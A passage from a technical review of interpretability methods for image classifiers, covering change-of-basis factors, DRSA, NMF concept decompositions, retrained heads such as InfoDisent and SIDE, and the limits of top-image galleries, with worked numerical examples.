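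About 8 of the almost 14 points in that gap come from the difference between base models. The two networks with built-in prototypes use an older base model, DeepLabV2, which scores 77.69% without prototypes. Building in prototypes therefore lowers the score by just under 6 points. PiPS would avoid that loss on any suitable base model, for the same algebraic reason as EPIC.

PiPS also works on point clouds, which describe a three-dimensional object as a set of points on its surface. Adamczyk and colleagues used a Point-BERT network trained to divide objects into parts, such as the legs and back of a chair. The network selects widely spaced centre points, groups each with its nearest neighbours, and calculates one vector of 384 numbers per group. These vectors replace the location vectors, and a prototype is a group of points from another object. The mIoU again matches the original network's,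 at 84.1% averaged by category and 85.6% averaged by object.

Point-BERT then passes the group vectors back to the points with a component from an earlier network, PointNet++. In its standard form, this component includes small non-linear layers. The outputs can still stay the same if the first of these layers absorbs the inverse rotation, but the score for "chair leg" is no longer a simple sum of the channels' contributions.

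### Choosing factors by their effect on the prediction

Purity and compactness depend only on the feature map. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, also insert an orthogonal matrix and its inverse, but they choose the matrix according to how much each factor matters to the prediction. Their factors are subspaces, which can combine many directions. For a single direction u, the relevance is

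R = (u · a)(u · c)

where a is the vector of activations and c describes how strongly the class's logit responds to each of them. In the last layer of an ordinary classifier, c is the class's row of weights. R is then the contribution that EPIC calculates for a rotated channel, before ReLU. EPIC uses this quantity to rank channels once U is fixed, whereas Chormai and colleagues use it to find U.

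In the running example, the average vector is (3.5, 3.5) and the class weights are (2, 1). The direction with the greatest relevance bisects the angle between these two vectors. It lies along (0.81, 0.58) and contributes 10.78 to the logit. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.28, which brings the total to the original 10.5. The rotation with the highest average purity instead leaves the axes unchanged and splits the same logit into 7 and 3.5.

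The simpler of the paper's two methods, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the single most relevant subspace in this way. It gathers the evidence for a class but does not divide it into parts. The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), finds several subspaces at once. For each subspace, it squares the positive relevance on every image, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives extra weight to the images where the subspace is most relevant. It then combines the results for all the subspaces using a different average, which falls sharply if any subspace has little relevance.

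Suppose two subspaces divide a total relevance of 16 across two images. If each subspace gets 4 on both images, the objective is 4. If each gets 8 on a different image, the objective rises to 5.7. If one subspace gets 8 on both images and the other gets nothing, it falls to 2. DRSA thus favours subspaces that specialise in different images and divide the relevance evenly.

Chormai and colleagues tested the result by deleting image patches in the order the explanation ranked them and measuring how fast the class's score fell. Lower numbers mean a faster fall and a better explanation. For a VGG16 with four subspaces, random subspaces scored 4.07, a version of DRSA that used the activations in place of the network's response scored 3.20, and full DRSA scored 2.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the subspaces to the activations, and a smaller part from accounting for relevance.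 Across six combinations of network and attribution method, full DRSA won five times and tied once, though some of the margins were within the error bars.

A more practical test used a known flaw in the VGG16, which partly recognises cartons by Chinese-character watermarks in the photographs. One of the four subspaces for "carton" responded to the watermarks. Chormai and colleagues added watermarks to a quarter of the images of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting that subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8, but that requires knowing about the watermarks in advance. The partial recovery is good evidence that the subspace captured something the network was using.

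These factors differ from EPIC's in other ways. Chormai and colleagues usually fit a separate matrix for each class, from 10,000 location vectors, while EPIC trains one matrix for all classes. They can also fit several classes together. When they did this for six kinds of butterfly, one subspace responded to white dots on the wings of both monarchs and admirals. With four subspaces in a 512-channel layer, each has 128 dimensions, so a subspace can contain more than one visual feature. Their explanations consist of one heatmap per subspace, with no gallery of matching patches.

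In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) train an orthogonal matrix to divide a language model's representation space into subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible. The matrix rotates the space so that, within each subspace, every data point has a close neighbour. In small artificial networks where they knew the true groups of features, this method recovered the groups almost perfectly.

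Huang and Hahn tested their method on circuits that earlier research had mapped in the language model GPT-2. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect of a given piece of information was in a single subspace. On a scale where higher means more concentrated, their method averaged 0.71 and a random rotation averaged 0.21, although neither matrix changed GPT-2's output before the replacements.

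## Splitting a class's weights into parts

A change of basis gives every class the same long list of channels. Tan and colleagues instead split each class's row of the weight table A into a short list of factors, perhaps three, such as head, belly and wing. They find candidate factors with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a 1990s technique for breaking data into parts that add together.

### Adding without subtracting

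NMF starts with a table F that contains no negative numbers and has one row per data point. It approximates F by the product of two smaller tables, which also contain no negative numbers:

F ≈ EP

Each of the k rows of P is a factor, and each row of E gives the amounts of the k factors that approximately add up to one row of F. The user chooses k. The usual algorithms alternate between improving E with P fixed and improving P with E fixed until the squared error stops falling. A computer can solve either half reliably but not both together, so runs with different starting values can end with different factors.

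Suppose a network with three channels encodes a head patch as (4, 1, 0) and a wing patch as (0, 1, 4). NMF can use these two vectors as its factors. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers, could use (4, 2, 4) and (4, 0, −4). Adding half of each gives the head patch, and subtracting half of the second from half of the first gives the wing patch. Both reconstructions are exact, but PCA's first factor blends head and wing, and its second contrasts them.

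NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, so it can't use the contrast. Without the contrast, the blend doesn't work either, because it would add wing values to every head patch and no other factor could subtract them. This is why NMF's factors tend to look like parts.

The factors found by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) do not always correspond to parts. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, ran NMF on two collections of face photographs. The factors resembled mouths, noses and eyes in one collection, but whole faces in the other, where the faces lined up less well. Hoyer obtained parts from the second collection only by also requiring each factor to have few large values.

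Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved that NMF recovers the true parts, up to order and scale, under three conditions. Every image must be a sum of non-negative parts, every part must have a pixel of its own for each position it can take, and the collection must include every combination of parts and positions. They tested a standard algorithm on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. It found all 16 limb positions, but the torso, which violates these conditions because it appears in every drawing, left faint traces in several of them.

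They also showed that if the data contain no zeros, many different factorisations fit equally well. If the head patch were instead (4, 1, 1) and the wing patch (1, 1, 4), these vectors could again serve as the factors, but so could (5, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 5). Both pairs reconstruct the patches exactly, but the head patch is a single factor under the first pair and 0.8 of (5, 1, 0) plus 0.2 of (0, 1, 5) under the second.

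The zeros in a ResNet's feature map help. But location vectors also contain context, so anything that all photographs of a species share could appear in several factors, as the torso did.

### From heatmaps to class scores

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied NMF to the feature maps of trained networks. They stacked the location vectors from a set of images as the rows of F. Each column of E then holds one factor's values, one per position, and putting these values back into the original grids gives a heatmap for each image.

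In photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The method worked on sets as small as five images and on subjects such as the Taj Mahal, which is not an ImageNet category. So the backbone encodes many parts consistently, but whether an explanation has "limbs" or separate "arms" and "legs" depends on the number of factors, k, that the user chooses. The heatmaps also have no connection to any class score. They show which patches the network encodes similarly, but the classification head might not use that similarity.

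Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, supplied the connection. They factorised the location vectors of one class at a time and kept track of what the factors miss. If L is the leftover, then F = EP + L. Let A_c be the row of A for class c. Leaving out the constant, the logit becomes

logit = (average of E) · P · A_c + (average of L) · A_c

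The first term splits into one contribution per factor. The second is the part of the logit that the factors do not explain, and the formula makes its size explicit.

Zhang and colleagues found that PCA reproduced the network's predictions slightly better than NMF with the same number of factors, but people found PCA's factors much harder to recognise. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, participants who were asked which of five factors matched a highlighted region chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF and 38% with PCA.

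*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises crops of images instead of single positions. If a factor is hard to understand, the method splits it into narrower ones by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops that activate the factor most. To rank factors, it randomly scales their amounts up and down, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much of the variation in the output each factor causes. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential factors were dirt and ski trousers, which people tend to wear when they shovel snow.

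This ranking is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it comes from an experiment on the network. But Fel and colleagues scale the factors within the reconstruction EP. Whatever EP does not reconstruct never passes through the network, so the ranking cannot measure how much it mattered.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced their features with an NMF reconstruction, and reran the classification head. With CRAFT's factors, only 40% of the images of trains kept the right label. A closer reconstruction does not necessarily preserve the predictions better. On ImageNet, the method of Zhang and colleagues had a smaller reconstruction error than CRAFT (0.296 against 0.451), but its predicted probabilities were further from the network's own (0.359 against 0.240 on a measure of mismatch where zero is perfect). A small error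 in the features can have a large effect on the prediction if it falls where the class weights are large.

Bhusal and colleagues extended NMF with a penalty for mismatched predictions. Compared with CRAFT, the mismatch fell from 0.240 to 0.220 for the ResNet-34 and from 0.400 to 0.221 for MobileNetV2, a smaller network.

### Making the sum exact

Tan and colleagues get an exact match by decomposing the weights instead of approximating the features. For each class, they run NMF on the location vectors of its training images to obtain k initial factors, p₁ to p_k. Next, they find the scales α₁ to α_k that bring the scaled factors as close as possible to A_c, measured by squared distance. A few factors can almost never reproduce all 512 weights of a ResNet-34 class, so this leaves a residual:

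R = A_c − (α₁p₁ + … + α_k p_k)

The last step divides R into k pieces, r₁ to r_k, and adds one piece to each scaled factor. The refined factors α_i p_i + r_i sum to A_c exactly. Multiplying each refined factor by the average feature vector v gives k contributions that sum to the original logit. Multiplying each by the individual location vectors gives k heatmaps.

Tan and colleagues try to split R into pieces whose heatmaps resemble those of the initial factors, so that the piece added to a head factor should also light up at heads. They normalise the heatmaps before comparing them, because people notice relative brightness, not absolute values. They found that dividing R in proportion to the factors' scales produced much worse factors, judged by whether they marked the same body part across images and under added noise.

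The search for these pieces is rather crude. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a set of trial solutions and usually replaces one per iteration. With three factors and 512 channels, the search optimizes 1,024 numbers using 1,025 trial solutions, but it stops after at most 100 iterations, so the result probably depends heavily on the starting point.

On bird photographs, three factors per class marked the head, belly and wing. Five added the legs and breast, and ten also separated the throat and tail. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find a part for which the network has no distinct features. *OPAL* makes the same criticism of both this method and EPIC. The objection is fair if the goal is a better classifier, but an explanation of an existing network should have this limit, because if the backbone encodes heads and wings alike, an explanation that separated them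 would be wrong.

### Who gets the residual

For example, a class might have weights A_c = (3, 2, 6) and two initial factors, (1, 0, 0) for the head and (0, 1, 0) for the wing. The best scales are 3 and 2, which leaves a remainder R = (0, 0, 6). The squared length of A_c is 9 + 4 + 36 = 49, and R accounts for 36 of that, or about 73%. If the average feature vector is (1, 1, 1), the logit is 3 + 2 + 6 = 11.

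The logit stays at 11 however R is divided, but the explanation changes:

| Share of R for head and wing | Refined head factor | Refined wing factor | Head's credit | Wing's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 4) | 5 | 6 |
| 3.6 and 2.4 (in proportion to the scales) | (3, 0, 3.6) | (0, 2, 2.4) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 and 1 | (3, 0, 5) | (0, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 |

For the same network, the wing matters slightly more than the head in the first row, but the head matters almost three times as much as the wing in the last row.

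Comparing heatmaps does not show which row is right. The pieces (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 5) produce heatmaps that differ only in overall brightness, and normalisation removes that difference. All three rows therefore get the same score on Tan and colleagues' criterion. Some other division, in which the pieces also contain values in the first two channels that cancel out, might score better, but the criterion does not distinguish 5 and 6 from 8 and 3.

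The choice also affects what happens when someone removes a factor. Tan and colleagues describe a network that mislabelled a photograph of an oboe. One factor of the wrong class responded to long thin pipes, and setting its contribution to zero corrected the prediction. In the example above, removing the head factor would lower the logit from 11 to 6 with the first division, but to 3 with the last. If the runner-up class had a logit of 5, removing the factor would change the prediction only with the last division. Whether such a correction succeeds therefore depends partly on how the method divided R.

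Dividing R among the initial factors is also awkward because R is perpendicular to all of them, as the leftover from a least-squares fit always is. R therefore gives a score of zero to any feature vector that is a weighted sum of those factors. In the example, (1, 1, 1) is the sum of (1, 1, 0), which the two factors describe fully, and (0, 0, 1), which they miss. All 6 points from R come from (0, 0, 1). In general, R contributes to a logit only through the part of a feature vector that the initial factors fail to describe, yet refinement credits that contribution to those same factors.

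That can still be the right answer. If the initial head factor captures what this species' heads have in common with other birds' heads, and the third channel responds to a dark eye stripe, then the 6 points do belong to the head. But the third channel could equally respond to the branch that the bird is sitting on. A separate heatmap of R would help to distinguish these cases, whereas spreading R over the other heatmaps makes them harder to tell apart.

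The residual is probably large in practice, for two reasons. NMF finds the factors that account for most of the activity in a class's feature maps, which for a bird will include features that many species share, whereas the class weights are trained to separate the species from 199 others. The class weights can also be negative, to count evidence against the class, and a sum of non-negative factors with positive scales can't produce a negative weight.

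### How much the initial factors carry

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet with and without the residual. They used a ResNet-34, a vision transformer called ViT-Base, and CoC-Tiny, a small network that treats an image as a set of points.

| Network | 3 initial factors per class | 5 | 10 | With R added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 16.4% | 20.4% | 28.4% | 75.1% |
| ViT-Base | 50.8% | 52.1% | 54.8% | 76.3% |
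| CoC-Tiny | 45.1% | 49.3% | 54.3% | 71.9% |

The last column only confirms the algebra, as EPIC's unchanged accuracy did. The other columns are informative because they show the accuracy of the initial factors alone. For the ResNet-34, three initial factors per class reach about a fifth of the network's accuracy. Using ten adds 12 points but still leaves accuracy almost 47 points below the network's.

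Tan and colleagues take the gap as proof that refinement matters, since it lets the factors tell classes apart. But the gap can also be read as showing that the factors NMF found, which people can recognise as a head or a wing, are not enough to reproduce most of the ResNet-34's correct decisions. On this reading, most of what separates the classes comes from R, which has no visible part of its own.

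An accuracy of 16.4% is far above the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 classes at random. Accuracy also depends on small differences between the top logits, so the 22% figure doesn't measure how much of the decision comes from the initial factors. Because the method fits each class separately, these factors could account for most of every logit and still put the wrong class first. A more direct measure would be the share of the winning class's lead over the runner-up that comes from R, averaged over many images. In the two-factor example, R supplies 6 of the 11 points in the logit, but the share in real networks could be higher or lower.

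The transformer's initial factors do much better than those of the other networks, reaching two thirds of its accuracy. But Tan and colleagues observed that the regions these factors mark are less clearly separated than in the other networks. This may be because a transformer mixes information from the whole image into every position, so that a few directions summarise the entire object rather than its separate parts.

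The transformer, ViT-Base, normally classifies from an extra vector called a class token, which gives 80.7% accuracy. To make the method apply, Tan and colleagues averaged the location vectors instead, which gives 76.3%. The method therefore preserves the predictions of a less accurate version than the one people would ordinarily use. They also set the transformer's negative feature values to zero before running NMF.

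### What the axioms can decide

Tan and colleagues argue that their explanations are faithful because they satisfy four axioms, or formal requirements, for dividing a prediction among the features that produced it:

- Sensitivity: a feature gets zero credit if the prediction does not depend on it, and non-zero credit if it does.
- Completeness: the credits sum to the prediction.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
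- Symmetry: two features that play exactly the same role get equal credit.

This use of "faithful" follows *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023), which showed that ProtoPNet's similarity maps violate established axioms. To fix this, it uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors, to divide each similarity score among the pixels of the input image. Tan and colleagues apply the axioms to the final feature map instead. Satisfying the axioms there does not guarantee that they hold for pixels, because each location vector mixes information from many pixels.

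The argument works as a criticism of earlier prototype networks. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, so a position can look bright on the map without affecting the score, which violates sensitivity. The map's values also do not sum to the score, which violates completeness. Linearity fails because taking a maximum is not linear. Using an average and a linear layer avoids all three problems.

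But the axioms concern credit for features, while the dispute is about how much credit each factor should get. Whether R is divided into 2 and 4 or into 5 and 1, the first channel contributes 3 points to the logit, the second 2 and the third 6, because these amounts depend only on A_c and the feature map. Each of the four axioms therefore holds for both divisions or for neither.

Any other set of vectors that sums to A_c also leaves the total and each channel's contribution unchanged. For example, using (100, 0, 0) and (−97, 2, 6) would credit the head with 100 points and the wing with −89, but the total would still be 11 and the three channels would still contribute 3, 2 and 6.

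Applying the axioms to the factors themselves does not help much in choosing a division. Completeness holds for every division, and linearity holds for any rule that gives the head a fixed share of R, whether a third or five sixths. Symmetry would require equal shares if the two factors played the same role, but here their scales are 3 and 2. (Tan and colleagues' own search may well violate linearity at this level, since normalising heatmaps is not a linear operation.) Choosing between the divisions requires a further assumption about what the third channel represents, or an experiment to determine it.

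One way to avoid the choice, based on the formula of Zhang and colleagues, is to list the residual as a separate term. The example would then become head 3, wing 2 and unexplained 6. This sum is as exact as the others and satisfies the same axioms, but its largest entry has no picture. For a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the drop to 16.4% without R suggests that this entry would often decide the prediction.

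## Training a new head on a frozen backbone

A method that reproduces the old logits has to account for the residual, even if it can't be visualized. InfoDisent, by Struski and colleagues, avoids this problem by discarding the old classification head. It freezes the backbone and trains a new head, designed to be interpretable, on the dataset's class labels.

### How the new head works

Like EPIC, the new head first multiplies every location vector by an orthogonal matrix U. In a 2024 lecture, *Interpretability and explainability of deep models*, Struski points out that the linear layer of an ordinary head could undo any such multiplication.

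InfoDisent removes this freedom by replacing the average. If K stands for a channel's values at all positions, then

pooled value = max(ReLU(K)) − max(ReLU(−K))

which is the highest positive value minus the size of the most negative one. A channel with the values 6, 1, 0 and −2 has an average of 1.25 but a pooled value of 6 − 2 = 4. With this rule, the logits depend on U in a way that the linear layer cannot undo. Training for accuracy therefore favours some rotations over others, whereas EPIC needs a separate goal, purity, to choose between them.

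The rule also makes the pictures more accurate. At most two positions determine what a channel adds to a logit, so a box around the peak marks the source of all the channel's positive evidence. But the pooled value no longer reflects how much of the image a feature covers. A channel with a value of 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere gets the same pooled value as a channel with 1 at all 49 positions. Opposite extremes can also cancel, so a channel with a value of 5 at a beak and −5 at a branch adds nothing to the logit.

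The last constraint is that no class weight may be negative, so a feature can support a class but not count against it. Struski and colleagues call this positive reasoning. The constraint also removes the sign ambiguity that affects EPIC's ranking, because flipping the sign of a row of U would flip the sign of the pooled value, and a positive weight could not become negative to compensate.

Requiring non-negative weights does not restrict the class probabilities the head can produce, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a channel in a two-class model has a weight of 2 for one class and −1 for the other. Adding 1 to both gives 3 and 0, which raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any table of signed weights can be made non-negative this way, one channel at a time, and evidence against a class then appears as evidence for the other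 classes.

### Training with a softened maximum

Picking the highest position is an all-or-nothing choice. A small change to U usually leaves the choice as it was, so training gets no signal about whether another position would have been better. During training, Struski and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-softmax, which gives every position a share:

share of position i = exp((x_i + η_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((x_j + η_j)/τ)

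Here x_i is the value at position i, η_i is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. Without the noise, values of 2 and 1 would get shares of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 at 0.2. The noise occasionally gives a lower value the largest share, so other positions are also tried during training. Struski and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.2 and finish by selecting a single position.

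The rest of the training is standard. The new head learns to give the correct label a high probability, and the training doesn't use the old head's predictions.

### Gains on birds, losses on ImageNet

The table shows each network's accuracy with its original head and with InfoDisent. The ImageNet results for the four convolutional networks (the two ResNets, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-L) come from Borycki and colleagues, and the rest come from Struski and colleagues. Stanford Dogs is a dataset of images of 120 dog breeds.

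| Dataset | Backbone | Original head | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet | MaxViT | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| CUB-200-2011, full images | ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| CUB-200-2011, full images | ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 79.5% |
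| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 86.6% |

The gains on birds may come from the pooling rule, since an average includes all the background around a small bird and a maximum does not. The results on cropped photographs fit this explanation. Cropping removes much of the background, and the ResNet-34's gain shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.1, while the ResNet-50's gain of 0.8 points becomes a loss of 0.2.

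The 13-point loss for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet is harder to explain. Freezing the backbone and taking maxima don't make such a loss unavoidable, because Janusz and colleagues do both in ProtoQuant and reach 77.9%. They compare location vectors with learned prototypes, usually about ten per class, instead of rotating the channels. On ImageNet, ten per class would be roughly five times the number of channels in the ResNet-50. But a shortage of channels can't be the whole explanation, since the ResNet-34 has only 512 and loses less.

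### How many channels a prediction needs

InfoDisent's head needed far fewer channels than an ordinary ResNet-34 to cover 95% of the absolute contributions to a bird's logit. For example, if five channels contribute 6, 3, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their absolute values sum to 10 and the first three reach 9.5, so three channels are needed. Struski and colleagues found the same pattern with other backbones and on cars and ImageNet.

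An explanation can still involve too many channels for a person to follow. Dubovik and colleagues examined InfoDisent's explanation of one ImageNet photograph for a 768-channel version of the Swin transformer. Twenty-one channels had an activation above 0.2, and the top four supplied only 30% of the class score. A fifth could raise that to 37.5% at most, so showing five channels would leave out most of the score.

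The channels do not always become more independent of each other either. Struski and colleagues measured the linear correlation between channels for 14 combinations of dataset and backbone, and found that it fell in nine. On ImageNet, it fell for two of the six backbones, stayed the same for two and rose for two. For ConvNeXt-L, it nearly tripled, from 3.0 to 8.7.

### SIDE's shorter explanations

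Dubovik and colleagues, including all three of InfoDisent's authors, designed SIDE to shorten these explanations. SIDE first multiplies each location vector by a trainable matrix that produces more channels than the backbone has, for example 2,048 from 768. This allows more prototypes than the backbone has channels, but it is no longer a change of basis, because 2,048 directions in a 768-dimensional space cannot be linearly independent.

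They also replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, which turns that class's logit into a probability independently of the others. A photograph of a rock python can then score highly for several kinds of snake, and an unclear photograph may not score highly for any class. Unlike with softmax, adding the same amount to every logit changes the probabilities, so requiring non-negative weights restricts what the head can predict.

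With a separate probability for each of 1,000 classes, the 999 wrong classes for each image could dominate training. SIDE uses an asymmetric loss that ignores a wrong class once its probability is below a small margin and gives less weight to the other wrong classes. With a margin of 0.05, a wrong class with a probability of 0.04 has no effect on training.

SIDE makes the weights sparse partly by changing how it keeps them non-negative. InfoDisent takes the absolute value of each weight, so a weight that reaches zero can grow again, whereas SIDE applies ReLU, which leaves a weight inactive once it drops below zero. Dubovik and colleagues then keep only the largest weights, an average of A per class. With A = 10 on ImageNet, 10,000 connections remain. This pruning lowers accuracy sharply, but further training restores it. A final training stage encourages the network to give only the correct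 class a probability above 50%.

| Dataset | Backbone | Original head | InfoDisent | SIDE | Prototypes per prediction in SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SwinV2-S | 83.4% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 8.6 |
| CUB-200-2011, cropped | ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 6.3 |
| Stanford Cars | ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 7.9 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 6.5 |

With A = 7, SIDE reaches 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet, and its explanations average 6.9 prototypes. Dubovik and colleagues count 768 prototypes per prediction for InfoDisent on ImageNet, which makes SIDE's explanations about 100 times shorter. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 768 include hundreds of channels with little activation. It is more useful that a person can look at every prototype that contributes to a SIDE prediction.

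This brevity comes from the retraining, not from the backbone's features. Janusz and colleagues found the same with their own head on bird photographs. Keeping only the ten strongest prototypes per class lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and further training recovered nearly all of the loss. They concluded that in a frozen feature space, the information that separates classes is spread over many prototypes.

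### Whose decision the explanation describes

Struski and colleagues show five prototypes for a photograph of an agaric mushroom: the cap, the white stem, a reddish shine, a strawberry-like texture and mossy ground. They write that these make it possible to "informally trace the decision of ViT", the transformer that supplied the backbone. But the new head made this decision, because it determines which of ViT's features count as evidence for "agaric". ViT's original head might have relied on the cap and given the moss no weight.

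The accuracy figures alone show that the old and new heads often disagree. The ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 80.8% to 67.8%, so the two heads must give different labels to at least 13% of the images. The true figure could be much higher, since these accuracies guarantee only that both heads are right on at least 48.6% of the images. A gain in accuracy also requires different labels, so the ResNet-34's improvement on birds means that the new head changed at least 2.3% of them.

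Equal accuracy would not show that the two heads make the same predictions. MaxViT loses only 0.1 points, but its two heads could still disagree on up to a third of the images if they made their mistakes on different ones. Struski and colleagues do not report how often the heads agree, and Dubovik and colleagues also report only accuracy in their main results. An agreement rate would be easy to compute. It would be most informative on the images that the original network gets wrong, because two accurate classifiers will agree on most of the others just by being right.

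*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, does measure agreement. It trains a separate model for each class to match a frozen transformer's decisions instead of the labels, then reduces each model to a scorecard that gives points when parts such as wheels or windows cover enough of the image. One school bus scores 14 points, above the 5 needed, while an ambulance scores 2 for its wheels. Across 20 ImageNet classes, the scorecards matched the transformer's yes-or-no decisions 98.4% of the time, with yes and no decisions weighted equally.

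Most of the "no" images were easy, however. When Tredowicz and colleagues used images from the five most similar classes that the transformer had rejected, the scorecards rejected only 62%. They also edited photographs by pasting pixels from another image over the parts that supported the class. When this changed the transformer's decision about a beagle or a school bus, the model behind the scorecard changed its decision only 2–4% of the time. So a model can match a classifier's decisions on almost every ordinary photograph and still respond very differently when those parts of the image are replaced.

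### Choosing between a readable head and an exact account

Most of this criticism doesn't apply if people intend to use the new classifier. It uses the prototypes to compute its output, so the objection that Chen and colleagues raised in 2018 doesn't hold, and SIDE can list every term in a class's logit. InfoDisent and SIDE are then best seen as networks with built-in prototypes that don't require training a backbone.

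Methods that train a new head are much less suitable for finding out why an existing classifier made a particular mistake. The new head may label the photograph correctly, which leaves no mistake to explain. It may also have faults of its own. When Janusz and colleagues made small changes to the test images, InfoDisent's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%, while ProtoQuant on a transformer lost only 0.35 percentage points. Both methods freeze the backbone, so the new head is a likely source of InfoDisent's weakness, and someone who read its explanations as an account of the original network could blame the wrong part. EPIC is better for this purpose because it divides up the logit that the original classifier produced, although that logit does not determine the factors.

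Readability and accuracy are easier to combine if only part of the new head has to be readable. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 part concepts and reaches 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for a standard linear classifier on the same frozen backbone. A small transformer then turns the concepts into the features used for classification, so a person can see which parts the network found but cannot add up their contributions to a class, as they can with SIDE.

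A new head can still show some of what the backbone has learned. In SIDE's explanations of dog breeds, one prototype responds to large pointed ears and counts as evidence for Chihuahua, Basenji and Pembroke. The ResNet-50's features must therefore contain a direction that responds most strongly to such ears, whether or not the original head uses it.

With InfoDisent, anyone who has the old weights can check whether a channel that supports a class in the new classifier also supports it in the old one. U is orthogonal, so AUᵀ gives the old head's class weights for the new channels, as in EPIC. If the new head gives a channel a much larger weight for "agaric" than for other classes, but the old head weights it about equally for all classes, the channel is a reason for "agaric" only in the new classifier. Struski and colleagues do not report this comparison.

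## Turning a factor into pictures

Class weights show how much a factor counts towards a class, but not what the factor looks like. A factor is a list of numbers, so people can interpret it only through pictures. Most methods make these pictures similarly. They run the training images through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the factor, and keep about five. Then they enlarge the factor's coarse grid of values to the size of each photograph and draw a box around the highest values. In EPIC, Borycki and colleagues draw the box around the peak. Each step loses information, so the pictures can mislead even if the factor is sound.

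### Five images out of 1.28 million

ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so a gallery of five shows one image in 256,000. The channel has its most extreme values on these five, but it also affects the logits for many other images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how the effects of a ResNet-50's channels are spread across images. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and certainty changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

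| Images with the highest activation | Share of a channel's effect, average of all layers | Share in the last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top half | 77% | 85% |

Fifteen images are 0.03% of the total, so in the last block a top image matters about ten times as much as an average one. But there are so few top images that together they account for almost none of the channel's effect.

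This matters because weaker activations often have different causes from strong ones. One channel in the last block had its highest values on snow and skiing and lower values on dog-like animals. If that channel supported the label "husky", a gallery would show snow. A viewer might then conclude that the network relied on the background, even if the dog had activated the channel.

*DUNE* (2026) notes that a longer list of top examples covers a broader range of activations and may reveal more of the concepts that a channel encodes. For some channels, though, even the highest activations share no consistent pattern. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) contrasts one such channel with one whose highest activations do share a pattern.

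A direct test of a gallery is whether it helps someone predict how strongly the channel will activate on a new image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran this test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 767 channels and similar units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones.

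Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, ran a harder version of this test with an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the judge. Their factors came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite features as a set of factors that are mostly zero. The original network represented the two test photographs similarly, but one activated the factor much more strongly than the other. When shown only the factor's top images, the judge chose correctly 61.0–74.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and network. Adding images with low activation raised this to 67.9–76.9%, and accuracy improved in all eight combinations of dataset and network. A gallery from EPIC could include such images with little extra work.

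None of these experiments used EPIC's channels, and a good change of basis might make a channel's weaker activations resemble its strong ones, but EPIC's training raises purity only on the top images. For a factor in the last layer, one could easily measure the problem by summing the factor's absolute contributions to a logit over a whole dataset and calculating what share comes from the five displayed images.

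### Different pictures, same predictions

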